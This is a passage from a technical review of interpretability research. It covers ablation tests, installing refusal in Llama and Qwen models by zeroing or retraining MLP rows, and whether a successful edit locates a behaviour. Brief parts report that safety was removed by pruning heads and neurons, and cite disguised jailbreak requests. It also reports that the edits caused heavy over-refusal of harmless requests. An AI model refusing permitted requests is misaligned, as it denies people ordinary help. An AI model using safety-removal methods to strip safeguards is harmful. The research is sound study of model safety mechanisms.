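The collapse is therefore not evidence against Wanda as people normally use it. Removing an equal share of rows from every layer, using Wanda scores to choose the rows within each, would show how much of the collapse comes from the choice of layers. For LRP, nearly all of the effect came from that choice.

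### Does removal measure importance or shock?

An old objection to these tests is that removing components may break the network, whatever those components were doing, by putting it into states that did not occur in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) raised this objection to tests that delete pixels from images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) later added random masking to such a test and found that the isolated blank pixels themselves caused part of the fall in a classifier's score.

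Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Rank the input features by an attribution method and remove the top k% from the training and test data.
2. Train a new model on the altered data, repeating the training five times to average out chance.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of models trained after random removal.

The new model is trained only on data with gaps, so gaps are not unfamiliar to it. If accuracy falls further than after random removal, the missing features held information that the others couldn't supply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposite procedure, keep and retrain, in which the new model sees only the top k% of features and should still learn the task.

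Retraining requires a new model for every point on the curve, which is infeasible for a large language model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) objects that the test evaluates the retrained model instead of the original model, whose behaviour needed explaining. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the results also depend partly on the structure of the data, independently of the model and the attribution method.

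The second of these objections is the most serious for rows. After retraining, the remaining rows may have learned to take over the function of the removed ones. The test would then measure how replaceable the removed rows are rather than what they did in the original model.

Eswar and colleagues keep the original model and give four reasons why shock doesn't explain their results. In their refusal experiment, they use layer-matched controls and check that the edited model still works normally. In the general audit, they zero the same number of rows on both sides of the test, so any general shock should cancel when they subtract one perplexity from the other. Removing rows at random also produces a gap near zero or below it, so zeroing rows doesn't create a positive gap by itself.

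The cancellation argument assumes that zeroing any row is equally disruptive. Zeroing a row whose output is normally large moves the model much further from its usual state than zeroing one whose output is already close to zero. If a selector puts rows with large outputs at the top, removing them will do more damage for that reason alone. Random removal can't rule this out, because the top and bottom of a random list contain similar mixes of rows with large and small outputs. It does show how disruptive zeroing is, since zeroing a random 5% of rows raises Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity from 10.6 to 5,647.

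The objection is much weaker for the half of the test that removes the lowest-ranked rows. An unfamiliar state can make a useful model fail, but it is very unlikely to make a damaged one predict text well. Llama-3.1-8B still has a perplexity of 12.6 without the 5% of rows that rank lowest in the consensus, so it can predict text well without them.

High perplexity after removing the top rows is harder to interpret, because it could result from the rows' importance or from the shock of removing them. Mean ablation, which zeroes each row's weights and sets its bias to its average output, could help separate the two. The remaining damage would come mainly from losing the information about the text that the rows' outputs carried.

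## Installing refusal by zeroing rows: an edit with controls

A ranking that identifies the rows a model needs for general language may miss the rows behind a specific behaviour. In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows of instruction-tuned models to make them refuse harmful requests more often. They compared the result with that of random deletions from the same layers, a control that the safety edits described earlier lack.

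Zeroing rows can add refusal because refusal competes with compliance. When a model is given a harmful request, some rows make it more likely to open with a phrase like "Sure", and others with one like "I must decline". Zeroing enough of the rows that promote compliance makes refusal the more likely response.

### Choosing the rows

The prompts come from CAST, a public dataset that covers five harm domains: hate, crime, adult content, medical advice and legal advice. Each harmful prompt has a harmless partner with similar content.

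1. Run the model on 64 pairs of prompts. At the last position of each prompt, compute a margin, which compares the logits of tokens that open a refusal with the logits of tokens that open a compliant answer.
2. Use LRP or IG to estimate how much each row raises or lowers the margin.
3. Keep only the negative contributions, which favour compliance, and average their sizes separately over the harmful and the harmless prompts.
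4. Convert each average to a percentile rank within the row's layer, from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the ranks into one score, and zero the k% of rows with the highest scores.

The score of a row is

S = (H − N) − λ · G

where H is its rank on harmful prompts, N its rank on harmless prompts, and G its rank for predicting Wikipedia text. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on rows that matter for language in general.

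Suppose λ is 0.5. A row with H = 0.95, N = 0.40 and G = 0.50 scores 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. A row with H = 0.99, N = 0.90 and G = 0.98 promotes compliance on harmful prompts more strongly, but it also does so on harmless prompts and matters a great deal for language. It scores 0.09 − 0.49 = −0.40, so the edit leaves it in place.

Using ranks avoids the scale problem of plain subtraction. The penalty is softer than the set rule because it moves rows that matter for language down the list instead of excluding them. However, ranking within each layer discards differences between layers, so the top row in a layer that hardly affects refusal gets the same rank as the top row in a layer that largely determines it.

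The paper defines the margin in two ways. The main text subtracts the highest compliance logit from the highest refusal logit, while the algorithm subtracts the average compliance logit from the average refusal logit. Nothing else in the paper shows which version produced the results, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both. The choice could change the results. If two refusal tokens have logits of 10 and 2 and two compliance tokens both have 8, the first definition gives 2 and the second gives −2. The first also credits only rows that affect the highest-scoring token on each list, while the second credits rows that affect any token on either list.

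Eswar and colleagues tried six values of λ and six values of k, from 0.5% to 10%. Of the 36 combinations, they considered only those where the model refused at most 10% of the matched harmless prompts and had a perplexity of at most 100, then chose the one with the highest refusal of harmful prompts. The penalty appears to help. For hate, with 2% of rows zeroed, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered perplexity from 21 to 13 and raised refusal from 70.4% to 81.4%. They state that perplexity gets much worse without the penalty, but give no figures.

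They made this choice on the same test prompts they used to report refusal rates, so the reported rates are somewhat optimistic. Neighbouring settings typically gave refusal rates within 10 to 20 percentage points of the chosen setting's rate.

### The edit against layer-matched controls

The experiment uses instruction-tuned versions of the general audit's three Llama models and of Qwen3-8B. Each refusal rate comes from 500 test prompts not used in the scoring. The layer-matched control covers only the LRP edits of Llama-3.1-8B, with three random edits for each domain.

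Eswar and colleagues give the unedited model's refusal rate for only two domains, hate and legal advice. The bracketed figures in the table come from *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), which measured the rate for all five domains on the same model with prompts from the same dataset. *C-ΔΘ* counts a response as a refusal if either of two classifiers flags it, and Eswar and colleagues use only one of those classifiers, so the bracketed figures are probably a little high for this comparison. All refusal rates are percentages of harmful prompts.

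| Domain | Rows zeroed | Unedited | LRP edit | Random, average | Random, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 48.8 (61.8) | 81.4 | 27.4 | 38.6 |
| Crime | 2% | – (42.2) | 92.6 | 26.4 | 36.0 |
| Adult | 1% | – (8.4) | 49.8 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Medical | 10% | – (12.2) | 76.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Legal | 10% | 2.4 (4.4) | 56.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The LRP edit beats the average control by 45 to 77 percentage points, and the sampling error of each rate is at most ±4.4 points. The choice of rows within each layer therefore makes a large difference. In the general audit, by contrast, LRP chose dispensable rows no better than random selection within the same layers.

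The edit's gain over the unedited model is smaller than its gain over the control. For hate, the edit raises refusal by 32.6 points over the unedited model's 48.8% and by 54.0 points over the control. The two gains differ by 21.4 points because the control's random deletions lowered refusal by that amount. For crime, the gain is about 50 points over the unedited rate in brackets and 66 over the control.

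Random deletion lowers refusal because it damages the model. Eswar and colleagues don't report perplexity or accuracy for the layer-matched controls, but they do for random deletions that weren't matched to LRP's layers. Zeroing 0.5% of the rows at random cut the model's GSM8K accuracy from 51% to 1%, and zeroing 2% lowered its MMLU score to about chance. A model that has lost 10% of its rows at random probably can't write a coherent refusal, so the control's 0.3% on medical prompts is weak evidence about whether those rows had anything to do with refusal.

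The LRP edit also differs from its control in two ways. It favours rows with a high contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, and it penalises rows that matter for language. A control that kept the penalty but replaced the contrast with random numbers would separate these effects. The closest edit in the experiment is based on mean activation. It uses the same penalty and lowers MMLU accuracy about as much as the LRP edits for hate, crime and adult content. Models edited this way refused at most 12.4% of harmful prompts in any domain, so protecting language isn't enough to install refusal.

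Researchers can also match a control on more than depth. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a stricter control for an edit that deletes 1,000 individual weights. It sorts the weights of each matrix into ten groups by size, then randomly draws as many weights from each group as the targeted edit removed from it. A similar control for rows would use random rows from the same matrix with a similar typical output size. Matching output size would help separate a row's importance from the general disruption caused by zeroing it.

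The same LRP edit for legal advice scored 56.0% when the researchers ran it alongside the controls but 48.0% in their main results. They describe text generation and scoring as deterministic, so the two runs should agree exactly. The 8-point gap is too small to undermine the comparison with the controls, but it makes smaller differences between methods hard to trust.

The other check would be to run layer-matched controls for IG and for the other models. Qwen3-8B has only the ordinary random deletions, which barely changed refusal of crime prompts, from 36.2% to 37.8%, while the LRP edit raised it to 97.4%. Unlike on Llama, comparing the edit with random deletions does not exaggerate the gain here.

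### Over-refusal and lost ability

The refusal rates in the first table look much less impressive given the edits' side effects. The next table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B from the researchers' main run, so its refusal rates differ slightly from those above. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Matched harmless refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
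|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.4 to 48.8 | – | about 30 | 68.0 | 51.0 |
| Hate, LRP | 82.4 | 0.4 | 78 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Crime, LRP | 90.8 | 0.8 | 88 | 59.9 | 18.8 |
| Adult, LRP | 48.6 | 0.8 | 68 | 62.3 | 22.7 |
| Medical, LRP | 74.2 | 2.8 | 62 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Medical, IG | 57.6 | 9.0 | 64 | 59.1 | 17.9 |
| Legal, LRP | 48.0 | 4.2 | 68 | 23.1 | 0 |
| Legal, IG | 54.0 | 9.6 | 64 | 49.4 | 6.1 |

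After the crime edit, over-refusal is low on the matched harmless prompts but high on OR-Bench-Hard. The model still answers more than 99% of the matched prompts, but it refuses 88% of OR-Bench-Hard, which is close to its refusal rate on the harmful prompts. All the attribution-based edits of this model raised refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. The search for the best setting may have contributed to this rise, because it limited refusal only on the matched prompts.

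The problem is even worse on Qwen3-8B, which already refused 60% of OR-Bench-Hard before editing. The LRP edits for crime and adult content raised this to 100%. These edits are selective on harmless prompts like those in CAST, but they don't help the model distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

The hate and crime edits, including those based on IG and the consensus, also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points. Perplexity stayed between 13 and 15, only 2 to 4 above the unedited model's. A perplexity test would therefore not have revealed the loss of more than 40% of the model's correct answers in mathematics.

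For medical and legal advice, the LRP edits destroy most of the model's general ability. Few rows have a strong contrast in these domains. The share with a contrast above 0.5 in either direction falls from 5.8% for hate to 1.9% for legal advice, so the search selects zeroing 10% of all rows, or about 138,000. Eswar and colleagues blame the number of rows removed rather than the attribution method, but the method influences that number. With IG, zeroing only 1% of the rows was enough in both domains, and the model kept some of its mathematical ability and most of its MMLU score.

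The limits in the search were also too loose to exclude broken models. A model with a perplexity of 40 or 50 meets the requirement of 100 or less, even if it can no longer solve a single mathematics problem. The smallest Llama model passed with a perplexity of 99 after its medical edit, up from 25. Of the 70 combinations of model, method and domain, 69 passed, so passing is weak evidence that a model still works. The researchers describe the edited models as diagnostic artefacts that are not for deployment, and recommend milder settings and further training for practical use.

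### New prompts, the same classifier

To test whether refusal extends beyond the CAST prompts, the researchers used SorryBench, a set of 450 harmful requests in 45 categories. They report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 76 to 98% of the relevant requests after the attribution-based hate and crime edits, and they call this strong transfer.

Random deletions gave 78% for hate and 84% for crime, compared with 94% and 86% for LRP. The IG edit for crime reached 76%, below random deletion. On this model, some of the attribution methods have a clear advantage over random deletion, but only for hate.

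The size of the gain is also unclear. Eswar and colleagues report that the unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama refused about 30% of SorryBench prompts. But they report refusal rates of 70% and 72% for hate and crime on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and Kasliwal and colleagues, using a different classifier, measured 75% across all categories for the 8-billion-parameter model. If that model's true rate was near 75%, some of the edits barely changed it.

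The other three models provide better evidence because their baselines are reported by domain. The IG edits for hate raised refusal on SorryBench from 52 to 98%, 70 to 96% and 86 to 98%, while random deletions reached 76, 58 and 78%. The results for crime are mixed. The LRP edit left the 3-billion-parameter model at its baseline of 72%.

These results don't rule out the possibility that the models have learned only how to begin a refusal. The edit selects rows by their effect on opening words, and the classifier that scores the responses is sensitive to typical refusal phrases. A response that began "I must decline" and then gave the requested help could therefore count as a success. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it unlikely given the results on SorryBench. However, they scored SorryBench with the same classifier, so testing on new prompts doesn't address its sensitivity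 to refusal phrases. Human readers, or a classifier that checks whether the response contains the requested help, would test this more directly.

### No attribution method wins everywhere

The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused after the best LRP edit, followed by that for the best IG edit.

| Model | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75.2 / 92.4 | 69.4 / 88.2 | 41.4 / 80.6 | 58.6 / 51.6 | 20.0 / 45.6 |
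| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.6 / 93.6 | 81.0 / 98.0 | 41.4 / 77.4 | 51.4 / 72.0 | 33.2 / 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4 / 84.4 | 90.8 / 83.8 | 48.6 / 54.4 | 74.2 / 57.6 | 48.0 / 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2 / 90.6 | 97.4 / 90.6 | 87.8 / 95.2 | 66.6 / 66.2 | 50.0 / 54.8 |

IG wins nine of the ten comparisons on the two small models, mostly by wide margins. On the two larger models, each method wins five, and nine of those ten differences are smaller than the 8 points by which one edit's score changed between runs. It is therefore safer to conclude that IG's clear advantage disappears on the larger models than to call the result a reversal between architectures, as Eswar and colleagues do.

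The exception is the medical edit of Llama-3.1-8B, where LRP leads by 16.6 points, but only by removing ten times as many rows and wrecking the model. IG's result for adult content on the same model depends on a relaxed limit on over-refusal. No setting met the original limit, so the researchers accepted an edit that refuses 18% of the matched harmless prompts.

They suggest that a method works best when its strongest rows are concentrated in the layers where the model computes refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's strongest rows for hate are in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's are in the first third. On Qwen3-8B, both methods' strongest rows are concentrated in early layers, LRP's more sharply. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't separately measure where each model computes refusal. It therefore doesn't predict which method will work better on a new model, and someone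 planning an edit would have to try both.

### Selective refusal by weight arithmetic

Kasliwal and colleagues install refusal by adjusting weights instead of deleting them. Their method, circuit-restricted weight arithmetic, works in three steps.

1. Score each output dimension of every MLP with EAP-IG, comparing runs in which the same harmful prompt continues with a refusal and with a compliant opening. Select the top 15 or 20% across the model.
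2. Train two copies of the model, changing only the weights behind the selected outputs. One copy learns to open with a refusal and the other with a compliant phrase.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, multiply the difference by a chosen strength, and add it to the original model.

The paper calls the selected weights columns, but it counts 4,096 of them per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, which is the number of rows in the down projection. Eswar and colleagues found that the rows most important for language are mostly in this projection, and their penalty tends to protect those rows. Zeroing such a row removes everything it writes to the residual stream, whereas adjusting it changes only part of that output.

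That difference probably explains why weight arithmetic does so much less damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on GSM8K stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the unedited model's 84.4%, and MMLU hardly changed, but scores for following formatting instructions fell by up to 8.5 points. The mathematics tests aren't identical, since this one includes four worked examples and the other includes none, but a loss of about one point is far smaller than a loss of 22 or more.

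The researchers also ran two comparisons to test whether the choice of weights matters. One trains all the MLP outputs. The other trains the lowest-ranked outputs, using the same number of outputs, training procedure and strength as the main edit. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Domain | Unedited | All outputs | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked |
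|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2 / 1.2 | 86.0 / 15.4 | 65.0 / 1.2 | 83.6 / 2.6 |
| Hate | 61.8 / 1.4 | 79.6 / 0.8 | 74.6 / 1.0 | 83.6 / 1.0 |
| Health | 12.2 / 1.2 | 49.2 / 13.8 | 19.0 / 0.8 | 51.4 / 10.8 |
| Legal | 4.4 / 1.2 | 46.8 / 7.6 | 18.8 / 1.6 | 42.6 / 6.2 |
| Sexual | 8.4 / 1.2 | 63.6 / 3.8 | 46.2 / 1.8 | 63.8 / 7.2 |

Kasliwal and colleagues describe the selection as the step their method depends on, but the table supports this only in part. Compared with training all outputs, selection gives a large improvement only for crime, where it cuts over-refusal from 15.4% to 2.6% at a similar level of refusal. For sexual content, it nearly doubles over-refusal with no benefit. The researchers also trained all the outputs through a low-rank adapter for 25 epochs but trained the selected ones directly for eight, so the selection may not have caused any of these differences.

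The comparison with the lowest-ranked outputs is cleaner. Training the highest-ranked outputs gives about 20 points more refusal of harmful prompts on average than training the lowest-ranked. Yet training the lowest-ranked still achieves more than half of the increase for crime, hate and sexual content. On Gemma-3-4B, the average advantage of the highest-ranked outputs is under 4 points. Training seems able to install much of the refusal almost anywhere in the MLP outputs, which isn't true of deleting random rows. The experiment lacks a layer-matched random selection, which would show how much of the remaining advantage comes from depth.

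The evidence that this edit works on new prompts is stronger than the evidence for row zeroing, because other classifiers scored the responses. On HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, refusal rose from 84.5% to at least 96.5% after every edit of Llama-3.1-8B. On 500 requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, it rose from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%.

However, Kasliwal and colleagues did not test their edits on OR-Bench-Hard, where row zeroing did worst. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused at least 95% of SorryBench requests about hate, legal advice and sexual content, none of which the edit targeted. The researchers take this as a sign that the domains share a mechanism, but the edit may instead have made the model refuse anything that sounds risky, which would look the same on a benchmark of harmful requests.

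Two of the three researchers behind this method also worked on the row-zeroing study, and all the results come from a single training run. No independent group seems to have repeated either experiment. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a different method to score individual parameters for their role in refusal. The high-scoring parameters showed little concentration by layer in a 1-billion-parameter model but were strongly concentrated in the second quarter of the layers in an 8-billion-parameter one. Kasliwal and colleagues selected mostly outputs in the first six layers and the last one.

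## What a successful edit shows about where a behaviour lies

Deleting or retraining a few components can change a model's behaviour, but this alone does not show that the behaviour lies in those components. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: editing these components changes the behaviour | The behaviour differs before and after the edit | Any edit of the same size would do the same |
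| Specificity: these components in particular do so | Random edits matched by layer fail | Other well-chosen sets would work too |
| Necessity: the behaviour depends on these components and no others | Every attempt to do without them fails | A better attempt would succeed |

Eswar and colleagues claim that their refusal edits show sufficiency and specificity, and they say explicitly that they do not claim necessity. They argue that pruning and safety editing need only sufficiency and specificity, whereas a claim to have found the mechanism needs all three. That standard is reasonable for an edit that adds refusal, because the user only cares whether the model refuses the right requests. It is too lenient for an edit meant to remove a dangerous ability, because the ability might survive in components that the edit did not change.

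Some researchers use "necessity" for a weaker test, in which they remove a circuit and check that the behaviour stops. Yu and colleagues broke Llama-3.1-8B's safety by removing 3.03% of its attention heads and 0.79% of its neurons, which raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. But when they searched for neurons alone, removing 0.32% of them raised the rate to 96.1%, so removing heads wasn't required. The main experiments also don't compare these results with a random removal of the same size.

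The effect of removing a component depends on how the model's components are connected. Suppose a model has two components, A and B. They could form a chain, in which B processes A's output, or they could be copies, each able to do the whole job alone.

| Wiring | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| Copies | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |

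In the chain, someone who removed only A could wrongly conclude that the behaviour lies in A alone, and with copies, that A plays no part.

### Two different lists that both install refusal

Edits based on LRP and edits based on IG both make models refuse more harmful requests, although the two methods select mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was between 3 and 6% for every model and domain.

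In Llama-3.1-8B, 1% of the 1,376,256 rows is 13,763. If two lists of length n share s rows, they contain 2n − s different rows in total, so

J = s / (2n − s), which gives s = 2nJ / (1 + J)

For an overlap of 5%, the number of shared rows, s, is about 1,311, or 9.5% of each list. The full range of 3 to 6% corresponds to 5.8 to 11.3% of each list. Eswar and colleagues understate the agreement by nearly half when they write that only 3 to 6 of every 100 top-ranked rows are shared.

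Two random lists of this length would share about 138 rows, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5%. The LRP and IG lists overlap far more than that, but about nine tenths of the rows in each list do not appear in the other.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace" in which many different sets of rows are sufficient. The low overlap between sets is good evidence against a single correct set, but there are several reasons to be careful about concluding that the subspace is redundant.

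The lists they compared differ from the sets of rows they deleted. Each list contains a fixed 1% of the rows, while the edits of Llama-3.1-8B removed between 0.5 and 10%. The LRP and IG edits of this model removed different numbers of rows in all five domains. For hate, the LRP edit zeroed about 27,500 rows and the IG edit about 6,900. The paper doesn't report how much the deleted sets overlap.

The shared rows might also account for much of each edit's effect. Eswar and colleagues could test this by zeroing only the rows that both edits select, then zeroing each edit's remaining rows while leaving the shared ones intact. If zeroing each remaining set still installed refusal, there would be two sufficient sets with no rows in common.

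Counting shared rows can also understate how much two methods agree. If LRP selects the gate row of an MLP neuron and IG selects the up row of the same neuron, deleting either row turns the neuron off, but the Jaccard overlap counts the rows as different. This could lower the overlap substantially, because 77.6% of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B are gate or up rows. Counting shared neurons as well as shared rows would show how much of the measured disagreement comes from this mismatch.

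The overlap between domains is another sign that a list depends on the method as well as the model. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP lists for hate and crime have a Jaccard overlap of 44.5%, so they share about 62% of their rows. The LRP and IG lists for hate share only about 9%. Changing the attribution method altered the list much more than changing the behaviour from refusing hate to refusing crime. Eswar and colleagues predict that a single edit built from both domains would install refusal in both, but they haven't tested this.

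### Deleting compliance does not locate refusal

Many different deletions could make a model refuse even if it had no backup copies. Suppose refusal and compliance compete, and the model refuses when refusal's margin over compliance is positive. On one harmful prompt the margin is −3, and 100 rows each lower it by 0.1. If their effects add up, deleting any 31 of these rows raises the margin to 0.1, and the model refuses.

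The 100 rows contain three separate sets of 31, each sufficient on its own. If 31 rows were chosen at random from more than a million, they would almost certainly include none of the 100, so each set would also beat a random control. LRP could find one set and IG another, and both sets could pass every test in the refusal experiment even though neither is necessary.

In this example, all 100 rows promote compliance, and the rows that recognise a harmful request and promote refusal are elsewhere. The edit removes the compliance rows, which oppose the refusal rows, and leaves the refusal rows unchanged. Eswar and colleagues also select rows by how strongly they promote compliance, so the location of those rows need not show where the model computes refusal.

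If the model had a backup set of rows that could promote compliance in place of the first, deleting the first set would leave the model as compliant as before. The success of both edits therefore suggests that there are many ways to shift the balance between refusal and compliance, not that the model stores refusal several times.

A more direct test would reverse the edit by deleting the rows that promote refusal and measuring whether the model starts to comply with harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues note that changing the sign of their score could produce this edit, but they withhold the code and any row lists for removing refusal because of the risk of misuse. The test would still need its own controls, because random deletions can also lower refusal.

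### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known evidence that finding a behaviour and editing it are different problems comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is easiest to change in the layer where it appears to be stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

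To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its activations.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. In their example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run with the original MLP outputs restored in five neighbouring layers at one token. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

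If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. Hase and colleagues scored each layer by its largest effect across tokens.

They then changed each fact with ROME, a method that adjusts the down projection of a single MLP so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They repeated the edit separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. The rewrite score measures success as

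(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

Tracing effects barely predicted rewrite scores, though layers with large tracing effects should have high scores if editing works best where a fact is stored. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

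These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Since edits succeeded at almost every layer, an edit's success at one layer is not good evidence that the fact is stored there.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to causal tracing, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer despite the noise. They used ROME and three other editing procedures. Across all combinations of task and procedure, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation in edit success than the choice of layer alone. The result for erasing facts is the most relevant to safety edits, since knowing where something is stored ought to help most when the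 goal is to delete it.

They attribute this to information accumulating in the residual stream over many layers, which lets an edit at one layer override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It measures which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas an editing experiment measures where changing the weights can alter the answer.

Hase and colleagues' results extend only partly to deleting rows. ROME writes new information into the model, while zeroing a row can only remove information, so there are probably fewer places where a deletion can produce a chosen behaviour. The experiments also cover only short factual sentences, whole MLP layers and two fairly small, older models. They didn't test whether a row's attribution score predicts how well deleting it works.

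### When random components do just as well

A matched random control should reveal an edit that would work anywhere, but it can fail if the edit suits the chosen components better than the random ones. Wang and Veitch found such a case in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025).

They started from a published method for making a model more truthful. It trains a simple classifier on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate. While the model generates its answer, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the average output for false answers towards the average for true ones.

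In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, Wang and Veitch compared editing the selected heads with editing 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads gave a much better combined score for truthful and informative answers (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that the effect is specific to those heads.

They then looked for the best edit to each set of heads by training a small change to those heads' outputs on pairs of true and false answers, leaving everything else fixed. The selected heads then did about as well as a version of the model trained through the attention outputs of all its layers, but random sets of heads often did just as well.

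The earlier advantage came largely from how the researchers built the edit. Both the choice of heads and the added vectors depended on how well a head's output separated true answers from false ones. A random head that separated them poorly received a noisy vector, so editing that head had little chance of working.

Editing even a single head could be enough to control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch optimised an edit for each of 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and the edits to five of them matched the fully trained model. None of these five heads had high classifier accuracy. If the sample is representative, editing any one of roughly 200 of the model's 1,024 heads could control truthfulness, though 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

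Location still made some difference. Nineteen of the 24 heads didn't match the fully trained model, and the originally selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. The study covers only one behaviour in one older model.

The same objection applies less directly to the layer-matched controls for row zeroing. Once a researcher has chosen the rows, zeroing has no strength or direction to optimise, so the random rows received the same treatment as the selected ones. But those controls don't show that a trained change to other rows would fail. Kasliwal and colleagues' training, for example, installed a good deal of refusal even through the lowest-ranked MLP outputs.

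### Self-repair after an ablation

Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is. In self-repair, other components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is active but adds 1.5 when A is inactive. Removing A lowers the logit by only 0.5, although A contributed 2 in the intact model. Removing both heads lowers it by the full 2.

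Self-repair is a particular problem for attribution because B's output is zero in the intact model. Gradient times activation therefore gives B a score of zero, and an edit based on that score would delete A and leave B in place. Scoring the components again after removing A could reveal B. Comparing A's direct contribution with the total change from removing A would measure the repair, which is 1.5 in this example.

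The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small have a role like B's. They may partly explain why altering the S-inhibition signal had the predicted effect less often in the ordinary model than in Senthil Kumar's condensed one, but his experiment didn't measure their contribution separately.

Self-repair can also make a successful edit harder to interpret. Deleting components changes the signal that later layers receive, and those layers may respond in ways they normally wouldn't. The new behaviour may then be computed in those later layers, even though the deletion triggered it.

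### Evidence that behaviours do have a location

The selected rows installed refusal far better than layer-matched random ones, so none of this means that every part of a model is equally involved in every behaviour. The low overlap between the LRP and IG lists doesn't imply that any rows would work either, because both lists favour rows with an unusually strong contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

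Circuits can also recur. Haider and colleagues repeated their search on Llama-3.2-1B with five random seeds for the masks and report that the selected heads, the share of components removed from each layer and the circuit's faithfulness all stayed highly consistent. Some late-layer heads in that model's circuit also have roles like those researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, such as copying the right name or suppressing the repeated one. Finding such similar roles in two different models would be surprising if circuits were arbitrary.

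However, repeating one method with new seeds mainly tests whether its search is stable. All five runs use the same objective and corrupt prompts in the same way, so they may all find the same circuit even when other good ones exist. Rank stability has the same weakness.

Comparing different methods on the same model is a better test of uniqueness, and the results for GPT-2 Small are mixed. Gu and colleagues treat all four S-inhibition heads, two of which are in layer 8, as essential to the task, but Haider and colleagues describe a highly accurate circuit with no attention in layer 8.

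Part of the difference may come from how each method removes components. In Haider and colleagues' circuit, a removed head still supplies its output from the corrupted sentence. If that sentence has the same structure, the output may preserve useful information about the repeated name's position. Even so, two circuits for one task in one small model can differ in whether they include heads with well-known roles. Anyone claiming that a circuit is unique therefore has to specify the type of ablation, the set of prompts and the required level of faithfulness.

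A circuit can also be minimal without being unique. Some of Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits contain no unnecessary edges, but a completely different set of edges could produce the same behaviour.

### What would establish necessity

Proving that a particular set of rows is necessary would require showing that editing any other set fails, and there are far too many sets to test. The number of ways to choose 1% of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B has more than 33,000 digits. The layer-matched test used three random edits per domain, which can show that a typical set of rows fails but not that every other set does.

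The practical approach is to search hard for a counterexample. For a refusal edit, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Find a set of rows whose deletion installs refusal.
2. Exclude those rows from selection, return them to their original values, and choose a new set from the rest.
3. Test whether deleting the new set installs refusal at a similar cost to the model's other abilities.
4. Repeat with other attribution methods and with a learned mask, excluding every set found so far.

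If editing a second, separate set also produces the effect, the first set wasn't necessary. There are at least as many ways to produce the effect as there are separate sets found before the search fails. Eswar and colleagues already have the scores needed to begin this test. If every search for a second set failed, that would be evidence that the first set is necessary, but its strength would depend on how thorough the searches were. Wang and Veitch's random heads also looked ineffective until someone optimised the edits.

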